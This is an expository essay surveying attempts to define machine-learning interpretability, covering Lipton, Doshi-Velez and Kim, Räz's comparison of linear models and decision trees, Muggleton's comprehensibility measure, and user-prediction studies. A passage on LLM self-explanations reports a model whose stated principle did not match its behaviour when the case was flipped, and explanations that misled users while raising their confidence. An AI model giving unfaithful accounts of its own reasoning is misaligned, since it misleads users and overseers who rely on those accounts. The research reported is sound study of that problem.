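# Defining interpretability: attempts to make the concept precise, and ways to settle questions without a definition

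## Why interpretability has no agreed definition

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a machine-learning model. Banks, hospitals and courts already use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or release from prison, and they want to know more about the next case than they can learn from a model's good record of correct answers. Most people who work on interpretability would accept the opening sentence as a rough description, but they disagree about how to turn it into a definition: what "understand" means, who has to understand the model, and how anyone could check that they do.

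### The basic vocabulary

A model is a trained system that maps inputs to outputs. "Trained" means that an algorithm set the numbers inside the model, called its parameters, by fitting them to data. A model can be as small as a formula that computes a price from an apartment's floor area, or as large as the language model behind a chatbot.

An explanation is a description meant to help people understand a model or one of its outputs. For example, "Each extra square metre adds 3,000 euros" is an explanation of a formula for apartment prices. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model does. If the formula adds 3,000 euros per square metre up to 150 square metres and only 1,000 for each one after that, the explanation is faithful for apartments up to 150 square metres and wrong for larger ones, even if a buyer finds it convincing.

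A global explanation covers a model's whole behaviour, and a local explanation covers its behaviour on one input. Christoph Molnar illustrates the difference with apartment prices in *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of his online textbook. The relationship between price and size may not be linear overall, but it may well be linear for a 100-square-metre apartment if its size varies by only ten square metres either way. Local explanations can therefore be more accurate than global ones, but an explanation of this apartment's price doesn't explain the price of a villa.

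A necessary condition for a property must hold whenever the property does, and a sufficient condition guarantees the property. For example, being even is necessary for a whole number to be divisible by six, and being divisible by twelve is sufficient. Nine is odd, so we know without doing the division that it isn't divisible by six. Similarly, if people can agree on something that interpretability requires, they might be able to show that a model is not interpretable before anyone has defined the word.

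### Several ideas under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that machine-learning papers routinely called some models interpretable and others not, without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone shared an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had only a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

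Part of Lipton's evidence was that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some wanted grounds for trust, some wanted hypotheses about cause and effect, and others wanted to check for discrimination or to know whether a model would still work in a new setting. Lipton illustrates the last concern with a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. According to Lipton, all these motives reflect a gap between the score that a training algorithm optimises and what people care about.

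Researchers also used "interpretability" for an equally varied set of properties. Many of these amount to transparency, which means understanding how the model works. Lipton distinguished three versions of transparency.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole, and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. The apartment formula passes easily. "Reasonable" is subjective, though Lipton thought human limits so tight that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. Decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the input, pose a harder problem. A tree of yes-or-no questions twelve levels deep can have 4,096 end points, yet each prediction requires answering only twelve questions. Someone could follow individual predictions without understanding the whole tree, so Lipton suggested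 that simulatability may itself divide in two, one version based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for each prediction.

A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed, however simple their arithmetic. These intuitive meanings can also mislead. A linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, and the weight looks meaningful in either case.

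Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. The proof also holds for a linear model with a million inputs, which no person could simulate.

Lipton contrasted transparency with post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Such an explanation might be a written justification, a list of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. His best evidence that the two concepts differ comes from humans. People routinely explain their decisions, so they are interpretable in the post-hoc sense, but nobody can step through the computations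 of a brain. Treating interpretability as a single property would therefore imply that people both have it and lack it.

After-the-fact explanations also raise the problem of faithfulness. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model generated explanations for them. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output could be plausible without describing why the first model acted. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where "leadership" and "originality" have served as cover for racial or gender discrimination.

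Researchers still disagree about what counts as interpretable. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), sharply distinguishes explaining an opaque model from using one that is interpretable in itself, and recommends the latter where the stakes are high. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) starts from her view and defines a model as interpretable only to the extent that a given person can understand its decisions from the model alone. This excludes all methods that explain a model after the fact. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) broadens the concept, since full understanding also depends on whether the developers released the code and described the training procedure.

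Lipton proposed that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first fix a specific definition. This is good advice for the author of a single paper, but it doesn't help readers compare two papers that use different definitions.

### A stand-in for goals that are hard to state

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They then acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation was still elusive. Many later authors borrowed their definition of interpretability. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) also adopts it, but notes that it is not generally accepted.

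Doshi-Velez and Kim's more original contribution was to explain why people want interpretability. Software that sorts letters by postal code does not need to provide explanations, because people have tested it thoroughly in use and its mistakes do little harm. They argued that the need arises when the problem is incompletely specified. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into the software. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will take the pills. An explanation gives people a chance to spot what the formal objective left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished incompleteness from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason with.

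Interpretability stands in for goals such as safety and fairness when nobody can state them exactly. Where researchers have formalised such a goal, as they have for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they have done rigorous work on it without needing interpretability. But interpretability need not be as hard to define as the goals it serves, just as a doctor can say exactly what a thermometer measures without listing every illness that causes fever.

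In place of a formal definition, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the system's explanations, and the researcher checks whether they make fewer errors, ideally against a baseline of explanations that other people wrote. It is the most direct test and the most expensive.
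- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to work out the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as how few inputs a model uses. This makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something real.

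These levels are a sensible way to gather evidence, but they leave open what it is evidence of. An explanation on the screen might improve doctors' diagnoses only by making them look twice. The system would then pass the most demanding test without anyone understanding the model better. Tests at different levels could also rank two methods differently, and without a definition it is hard to say which result should count. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the links between the levels as open problems. They hoped to find the underlying factors by filling a large table with the performance of many methods on many real tasks and looking for patterns in it. They conceded that every cell would need its own costly experiment.

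### Whether a definition is possible

Some specialists doubt that interpretability will ever have a general definition. Murphy's advanced textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) is usually cited for the claim that there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability "and there never will be". Murphy may not have written that sentence himself. He thanks Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who specialize in interpretability, among the people who helped write the book's sections and chapters, but he doesn't say who wrote which.

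The usual reason for pessimism about a definition is that interpretability depends on who is looking and why. A statistician understands a regression table that baffles a patient. In the keynote talk *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim (2021) drew a parallel with the philosophy of science. From the 1940s, philosophers proposed a series of general models of explanation, based on laws, statistical relevance, causal mechanisms and unification. Pragmatic theories later brought in the context of the person asking. Kim doubted that anyone would find a single best model of explanation "without context".

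Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, regard the missing definition as a defect that researchers can and should fix. They call the field ill-posed, meaning roughly that its central question is not stated well enough to have an answer. They argue that the community has not formalised an agreed definition, and that engineers cannot learn from the informal ones how to build an interpretable model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing definitions provide no formal way to test for interpretability. It proposes a definition based on a match between the model's inferences and the user's. It also answers Murphy directly, arguing that a definition can refer to a particular human and still be mathematical.

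They are right on that point. Whether a shop is within walking distance depends on the walker, but we can still define the phrase by specifying the walker and the time available. Dependence on the user rules out only a definition that omits the user, and Kim's remark about context commits her to nothing stronger. "Never" is also a forecast, and no impossibility proof supports it. A practical doubt remains, because Barbiero and colleagues assume that a description of the user's possible mental models is already given, and producing one for an actual doctor could be about as hard as the original problem.

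Calling the field ill-posed seems too strong, however. If doctors catch more errors with a certain kind of explanation, that finding holds whatever "interpretable" means. The lack of a definition is a problem when someone wants to generalise, compare methods, or certify that a model is interpretable.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's internal workings, do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although it points to one recent proposal based on causation. Many researchers work on the assumptions that a network stores intermediate variables, called features, in its internal activity, that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together carry out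 algorithms that people can, at some level, understand. The paper lists the formal definition of a feature among the field's open questions, but settling it would still leave "understand" undefined.

### What a definition should do

These disputes suggest four requirements for a useful definition.

1. It should classify the clear cases correctly. A two-input price formula is interpretable to a buyer who can multiply. A network with billions of parameters, handed to the same buyer as a list of numbers, is not.
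2. It should be testable. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) sets a similar standard for actuaries, who need a definition thorough enough to yield a concrete verdict on a given model.
3. It should say for whom the model is interpretable and for what purpose. A nurse at a bedside has seconds to understand one output, and a scientist may have days to study the whole model.
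4. It should not hide the difficulty in another undefined word. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of a paper against interpretability requirements makes this complaint: to call a system interpretable when it is "understandable" leaves open what understandable means.

The requirements conflict. A limit of twenty nodes on a decision tree is testable, but it would count a tree as interpretable even if its inputs were meaningless codes. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording correctly excludes that tree, because nobody could present it in understandable terms, but it relies on the word "understandable," which the fourth requirement forbids.

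## Linear models and decision trees: do simple models share one property?

A useful definition of interpretability has to get the clear cases right, so one way to look for a definition is to take models that nearly everyone calls interpretable and work out what they have in common. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) tried this with linear models and decision trees in *ML interpretability* and concluded that they are interpretable for different reasons. He thinks we can say clearly what makes each kind of model interpretable, but shouldn't expect to find one property that they all share.

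### What Räz wants to understand

Räz asked what it takes to understand the function a trained model computes, which is the rule that assigns an output to every input. He set aside how training produced the model and whether its predictions match the world, and he considered its inner workings only where they help us understand the function. He calls this global kind of understanding functional interpretability.

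Räz argues that this is necessary for understanding a model, but he doesn't think it is sufficient. For example, someone has to know that a model treats older applicants badly before they can work out why.

According to Räz, we understand a function to the extent that we grasp it. To avoid leaving "grasp" undefined, he borrowed two criteria from the philosophy of science. The first is whether a person can reason about the function, manipulate it and work out what the output would have been for a different input. The second is whether she can roughly anticipate its behaviour without calculating, for example by looking at a graph. Grasping is more than a feeling of understanding, because people can teach it and check whether someone has it.

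### A formula and a tree

Consider two models that predict a baseball player's salary from the number of years he has played in the major leagues and the number of hits he made last season. The first is a linear model, with numbers invented for illustration:

salary = $10,000 + $40,000 × years + $1,000 × hits

For a player with 3 years and 100 hits, it predicts 10,000 + 120,000 + 100,000 = $230,000.

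The second is a small decision tree from a textbook, which Georgia Tech (2019) reproduces in its lecture slides. A teaching notebook, *Adapted from Chapter 8 of An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, gives the predictions in dollars. The tree has three end points, or leaves:

- Under 4.5 years: $166,000.
- At least 4.5 years and under 117.5 hits: $403,000.
- At least 4.5 years and at least 117.5 hits: $846,000.

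Suppose you can study each model only near the player with 3 years and 100 hits. In the linear model, an extra year raises the prediction by $40,000 and an extra hit raises it by $1,000. If you know the model is linear, you know these increases are the same everywhere, so you know the whole function. For a player with 5 years and 120 hits, you add $80,000 and $20,000 to the original $230,000 and get $330,000, the same as the formula gives.

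In the tree, an extra year or an extra hit leaves the prediction at $166,000. The tree predicts $846,000 for the player with 5 years and 120 hits, but you couldn't learn that from these two changes, which would look the same if the model predicted $166,000 for everyone. Knowing that the model is a tree doesn't help, because you can't infer its behaviour in other regions from its behaviour in one.

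Räz therefore says that we grasp linear models from the bottom up and trees from the top down. We can see from a linear model's formula that each input makes its own contribution and that the contributions add up. With a tree, we start from the partition, the way the tree divides all possible players into groups, and then look up the value for each group. The partition is easy to describe because the tree makes one split at a time, so the answers that lead to a leaf also describe the group. A partition into arbitrary rectangles could be much harder to describe.

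### The search for a shared property

Räz considered several mathematical properties that might explain why both kinds of model are easy to understand. Small trees can lack all of them.

The baseball tree is not linear. It isn't continuous either, because for a player with 120 hits the predicted salary jumps from $166,000 to $846,000 at 4.5 years, and a function that isn't continuous can't be smooth. A function is monotone in an input if raising that input never increases the output in one place and decreases it in another. The baseball tree is monotone, because more years or more hits never lower the predicted salary, but some equally simple trees are not. For example, a tree might price apartments at 400,000 euros if the building is under 20 years old, 250,000 if it is between 20 and 90, and 350,000 if it is older, because buyers like period buildings. That tree also has three leaves and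 is just as easy to grasp, but it isn't monotone because the price falls and then rises with age.

Only constant functions, which give the same output for every input, belong to both families. A tree has finitely many leaves, so it can produce only finitely many outputs, whereas a linear model with a non-zero weight produces infinitely many as the input with that weight varies continuously. Räz reasonably calls constant functions maximally interpretable, but a definition that covered only them would be useless.

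This result depends on Räz's assumption that inputs are continuous, and he acknowledges that the analysis still needs extending to other kinds of input. If the only input is whether a building has a lift, a tree with one split might predict 200,000 euros without a lift and 250,000 with one. The linear formula 200,000 + 50,000 × lift, where "lift" is 1 or 0, gives the same predictions. So for yes-or-no inputs, linear models and trees overlap more than Räz's argument suggests, although a tree in which the lift matters only above the third floor would still not be linear.

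His list of candidates isn't exhaustive either. For example, the baseball formula and the baseball tree both have short descriptions, which is a mathematical property of a kind. But a short description isn't enough to make a model interpretable, because a short program can scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could anticipate the output. In a later chapter, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) says that we can understand a function globally if it is simple, but that simplicity takes different forms and has no formal characterisation.

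### Additive models and MARS

Perhaps linear models and trees are two extremes, and a more general kind of model would show what they share. Räz examined two candidates for this more general kind.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum in a linear model but replaces the straight lines with curves:

salary = constant + curve for years + curve for hits

A GAM might predict that salaries rise for the first ten years of a career and then fall. A reader can plot each curve separately, because the effect of a change in hits doesn't depend on years. This is one of the things that make linear models easy to grasp. GAMs lose another, because a reader can't infer the whole function from one point. The curve at three years doesn't reveal what happens at fifteen.

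How much the additive form helps also depends on the curves. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how hard it is to compute various explanations of a GAM, such as the smallest set of inputs that fixes a prediction whatever the other inputs are. With continuous inputs, a computer can find this set efficiently if the curves are splines, which consist of polynomial pieces, but not if each curve is a neural network, unless P = NP. The difference disappears when each input has only a few possible values. These results concern exact explanations, and a reader with a plot could still see roughly where each curve peaks, but they are a reason not to treat "additive" as a synonym for "interpretable".

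MARS is a more direct attempt to combine the two families. *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* (Friedman, 1990) presents it as a generalisation of both tree-style partitioning and additive models. Friedman thought that accuracy is all that matters if you only want predictions, but that interpretability is also very important if you want to understand the system that produced the data.

The building block of MARS is a hinge, which is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight slope on the other. Write (years − 4)₊ for the number of years beyond 4, or zero if there are none. A small MARS model, again with invented numbers, might be:

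salary = $150,000 + $60,000 × (years − 4)₊ + $1,000 × (years − 4)₊ × (hits − 100)₊

The model predicts $150,000 for anyone with up to 4 years. For a player with 6 years and 90 hits, it predicts 150,000 + 120,000 = $270,000, and with 130 hits it adds another 1,000 × 2 × 30 = $60,000. The thresholds divide the players as a tree does, but the slopes come from linear models and the prediction never jumps. Friedman also showed how to group the terms by the inputs they contain, so a reader can plot the effect of years alone as a curve and the joint effect of years and hits as a surface.

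The MARS training algorithm first adds too many terms and then prunes them. To choose where to stop, it weighs the model's error against its complexity. Räz points out that this complexity is a sum of two things, since a model becomes less simple when it uses more variables and also when it uses more splits. Adding the two requires deciding how many variables a split is worth, and that decision can change which models count as simpler. Räz sees no theoretical justification for any particular rate, so MARS contains both kinds of simplicity without unifying them.

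The penalty in MARS may not tell us much about human understanding, because it exists to stop the model from fitting noise, not to measure how hard the result is to read. An experiment could compare how much an extra split and an extra variable each reduce readers' understanding, which would give the exchange rate between the two an empirical basis for those readers.

### Four dimensions without a common scale

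Räz drew four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. A function becomes harder to understand as it has more inputs, as the model gets larger, as the effects of single inputs become less linear, and as the inputs interact in more complex ways. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the baseball tree, for instance, hits matter only for players with at least 4.5 years of experience.

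The four are hard to combine into one score. Most people could easily follow a tree with three questions about three different inputs, but such a tree can have an interaction among all three, and a function of three interacting inputs is hard to plot. A rule that models stop being interpretable when more than two inputs interact would therefore exclude some trees that are easy to follow. GAMs and MARS pose a similar problem, since GAMs allow complicated curves but no interactions, while MARS allows some interactions between simple pieces. Without a single score, we also can't set a threshold above which a model counts as interpretable, so Räz expects necessary and sufficient conditions to be even harder to find.

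We can still rank some models without deciding how to weigh the four dimensions against each other. For example, a large neural network does worse than the baseball formula on all four.

Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counted non-zero weights in linear models and nodes in trees, and avoided the harder comparisons by comparing interpretability only within each family. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposes measures that apply to any model because they depend only on its predictions: the share of inputs it uses, the share of possible interactions it contains, and the share of inputs with non-monotone effects. On these measures, the baseball formula and the baseball tree differ only in that the tree has an interaction. That seems reasonable, but a monotone tree with a thousand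 leaves could score the same as the three-leaf baseball tree, since none of the measures counts leaves.

Räz considers this variety harmless. He rejects Lipton's suggestion that interpretability is ill-defined and Krishnan's doubt that it is worth pursuing for its own sake. He argues that for each class of model, we can say quite precisely what we understand and how we understand it.

### Lipton's doubts about linear models

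Lipton denied that linear models and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. He argued that either could be less transparent than a compact neural network, given enough inputs or enough depth. Räz accepts the point about size but replies that it applies to every kind of model, which is a reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. The number of inputs a model uses also matters. A tree with three leaves has two splits, so it uses at most two inputs even if the dataset contains ten thousand.

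Lipton also objected that the weights of a linear model can change with the choice of inputs, as in his flu example, and that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks. Räz sets both objections aside because they concern how the model relates to the world.

This works for the flu model, where we can know what the formula computes without knowing whether the weight on vaccination reflects anything true about flu. It works less well for engineered inputs. If an input is called "component 17", a doctor may know that each unit raises the risk score by 0.3 and still have no idea which patients will score highly. She understands how the score depends on component 17, but she needs to understand how it depends on the patient.

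### Why a definition based on the user survives

Interpretability could have a general definition even if Räz is right that simple formulas and small trees share no mathematical property that explains why people understand them. We could define it by what a given person can do with a model, such as predict its outputs. We can define a poison in a similar way, by what a given dose does to a body, even though cyanide and snake venom have very different chemical structures.

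Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran a test of this kind on 1,000 people. Each participant saw a model from each of Räz's two families, a decision tree and a logistic regression (a linear formula with an extra step that turns the result into a yes or no), as well as a small neural network. Participants worked out each model's output for one input and then judged its output for a slightly different one. Among the 930 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 594 got both right for the tree, 425 for the logistic regression and 337 for the neural network.

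The researchers also hoped that the number of operations a model performs would predict how well people did. People were clearly less accurate on trees that required more operations, but there was no clear trend for the other two models, possibly because their operation counts varied less. So in this experiment the shared task was more useful than the shared formula. But the task didn't measure what Räz has in mind, because participants computed the logistic regression by filling in a worksheet, which someone can do correctly without any grasp of the function as a whole.

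Räz's own account allows a general definition. He judges both families by whether people can grasp the function, though how they grasp it varies. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but we can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. The comparison seems to count against him, because even with this variety of methods, logicians have a general definition of a formal proof: each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

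His argument does show that a user-based definition has to choose its tasks carefully. A reader of the baseball formula can tell immediately how much one more hit is worth for every player, while a reader of the tree has to know which player is being considered. But it is easier to tell which players get the same prediction from the tree, where a reader can see this at once, than from the formula, which requires solving an equation.

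## Defining interpretability by what people can predict

If interpretability depends on what people can do with a model, we can try to define it by their score on a test. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed such a test in 1988. His "ultra-strong" criterion requires a learning system to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the training data. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned this criterion into measurable quantities and ran the test on students.

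### Accuracy after brief study

Muggleton and colleagues took their inspiration from school comprehension tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. Their readers study a rule, in the form of a short logic program. The comprehensibility of a rule P for a population S is:

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S classify new, randomly drawn cases, after studying P briefly and without looking at it again

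Inspection time is how long people in S study the rule, on average, before they apply it. Textual complexity is the total number of occurrences of variables, functions and predicates (named relations such as "father"). For example, a program that defines "great-grandparent" using only "father" and "mother" needs eight lines, one for each combination, and has a textual complexity of 96. If the program defines "parent" first, it needs three lines and its textual complexity falls to 24.

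An invented rule for a hospital ward illustrates comprehensibility: call a doctor if the patient's MAP is below 65. MAP is mean arterial pressure, or (systolic + 2 × diastolic) / 3. Four nurses and four office workers study the rule for a minute, put it away, and then each classify ten new patients from the patients' systolic and diastolic readings. Half of the patients need a doctor.

| Group | Correct answers out of 10 | Comprehensibility |
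|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 10, 9, 10, 9 | 38/40 = 0.95 |
| Office workers | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 22/40 = 0.55 |

The office workers do little better than a coin toss, so the score depends on the population as well as the rule. It also depends on how the rule is worded. Reworded as "Call a doctor if systolic plus twice diastolic is below 195", the rule picks out the same patients, but office workers who can add might score 0.9.

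The mean score can hide large differences between people. The eight people average 0.75, although none of them scored between 0.6 and 0.9. The mix of cases can also inflate the score. If only one patient in a hundred needed a doctor, someone who had never seen the rule could score 0.99 by always answering no. Researchers therefore need to balance the cases or compare the score with what people achieve without the rule.

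### Agreement and improvement

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, compare two systems, either of which can be a person. System B is δ-interpretable by system A on an input x if their outputs nearly agree:

distance between A's output and B's output on x < δ

The degree of interpretability is the share of inputs on which a person's answer comes within a tolerance δ of the model's. If δ is 20,000 euros and a buyer's valuations come that close to a pricing model's on 80 out of 100 apartments, the model's degree of interpretability for her is 0.8.

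This has odd consequences if A's output is the person's own answer to the problem. A buyer who is good at valuing apartments would count as understanding every accurate pricing model, even those she has never seen. If she knew a model's formula by heart but rightly rejected its price for an unusual apartment, she would count as not understanding the model for that apartment. Pan and Zhang have a stricter version for systems whose intermediate results are visible, in which each of B's steps must closely match one of A's, in the same order, though A may have extra steps.

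Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, start from a "target model", which might be a person, a linear formula or anything else that performs a task. A procedure is δ-interpretable relative to that target if the information it supplies reduces the target's error enough:

error with the information ≤ δ × error without it

A smaller δ means greater interpretability. In one example, the target was an engineer at a semiconductor factory. Given a list of at most four rules learned from production data, he traced a problem to some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19% and δ was 0.95. In another example, the target was a linear formula for predicting medical costs. Adding 19 diagnosis categories cut its error from 103.64% to 95.83% of average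 costs, giving a δ of 0.925.

Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that people who ask for an interpretation want something relevant to their task, and that without a test of relevance anything could count as an explanation of anything else. But information can be useful without helping people understand the model. For example, doctors' diagnoses can improve only because an explanation makes them look again. The definition even allows the information to come from an "oracle" with no complex model behind it.

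### Students and logic programs

Muggleton and colleagues ran their first trial on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog. The students saw a family tree and four rules, each labelled only "p", which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. They answered seven questions about each rule and tried to give it a meaningful name.

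Students who named the grandparent rule correctly averaged 6.56 out of 7, and those who named it wrongly averaged 5.04. The ancestor rule, which refers to itself, was the hardest. Only 32 students named it correctly, and those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. Students who spent longer studying a rule tended to score lower (correlation −0.38).

Shortening the program helped little. For great-grandparent, the shorter version, which used "parent", raised scores only when the relations had meaningless names and students answered the questions before naming the rule. Even then the effect was borderline (p = 0.09). This is a reason to test people rather than rely on the length of a rule.

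The second trial tested Michie's criterion on 43 other students. The researchers disguised the grandparent rule as a rule about chemical reactions and asked 22 of the students to work it out from examples. Only one succeeded, and the 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After they saw the rule that a learning program called Metagol had found from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. The students who saw Metagol's rule without first searching for one averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. So students learned something from the program's rule that almost none of them could learn from the data.

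At least in the family-tree trial, these scores don't quite measure comprehensibility as defined. The web page showed the rule again with the first question, and it is easier to follow a rule in front of you than to apply one from memory.

*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) cites Muggleton's definitions to rebut Molnar's statement that interpretability has no mathematical definition. It also points out that an expert may understand what a rule says and how to apply it, yet see no reason why it should work. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applies Michie's criterion to explanations written by language models and concludes that these are not yet enough to teach people a strategy.

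### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can predict a model also use it better. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Within each experiment, everyone who had a model's help saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the formula or had to treat the model as a black box. The two-feature formula was:

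price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split among these four presentations and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real sale price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who had a model but saw no formula.

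Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better on average by copying it. The study also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula prices at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

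The result held in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high. It disappeared when 1,000 people valued every apartment on their own before they saw the model. It came back in the final experiment, with 800 people, except among those who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the numbers in the formula distract people from the apartment itself.

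In these experiments, two definitions of interpretability give different results. The two-feature formula was clearly the most interpretable presentation if interpretability is the ability to predict the model. Dhurandhar and colleagues propose defining it as improvement at the task, and by that definition the formula had no clear lead. In the first experiment, all four presentations helped people value ordinary apartments, and the formula helped no more than the black boxes.

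Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a hidden property that affects several measurable outcomes, and think we should judge what counts as interpretable by users' behaviour. But when the outcomes conflict, behaviour alone doesn't show which one to use. Participants' scores also don't reflect how the formula helped the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box.

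### Do explanations help people predict language models?

Researchers can test whether a large language model's own explanations help people predict its answers, even though nobody can step through its calculations. Typically, they show someone a question and the model's answer, then ask what the model will answer to a related question. They compare how accurate the predictions are with and without the explanation.

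Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test on 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

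Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains, but their predictors were other language models. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Their measure divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

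An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.1/0.3, or about 33% of the possible improvement. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. However, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving into four women. It drove on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

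It's unclear how well such results apply to people. When Hong and Roth gave a language model the same questions as their volunteers, its predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match about half the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses a model in place of people, on the grounds that the model's scores correlate with people's judgments of how useful explanations are. But those judgments may not be a good guide either, given how confident Hong and Roth's volunteers became.

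In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that a predictor can score well without knowing how a model works. They asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label documents, for example by the profession of the person described. On several datasets, a predictor given only the task and the category names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's behaviour, was right more than 70% of the time. Giving the correct label every time would have scored only 50%, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases. When the researchers hid the category names behind labels such as "Class 0", the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

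An explanation's content seems to matter more than how well it reads. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting explanations in more fluent prose did not necessarily help a language model predict another model's answers.

### Prediction without understanding: the memorised table

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans from ten yes-or-no facts about the applicant, including whether they live in a certain district. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and a clerk memorizes the decision for every one, so she can predict the model perfectly. But to find out whether it ever rejects people just because of their district, she may have to compare 512 pairs of applicants. She also doesn't know how the model reaches its decisions.

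Defenders of Muggleton's definition can point to the words "brief study". Nobody memorises 1,024 decisions in a few minutes, and with thirty yes-or-no inputs the table would have more than a billion entries. Someone who predicts such a model well on varied new cases must have found some pattern in it. For very small models, defenders can accept that memorising the table is enough to make the model interpretable, because someone who knows all four outputs of a model with two yes-or-no inputs knows everything about the function.

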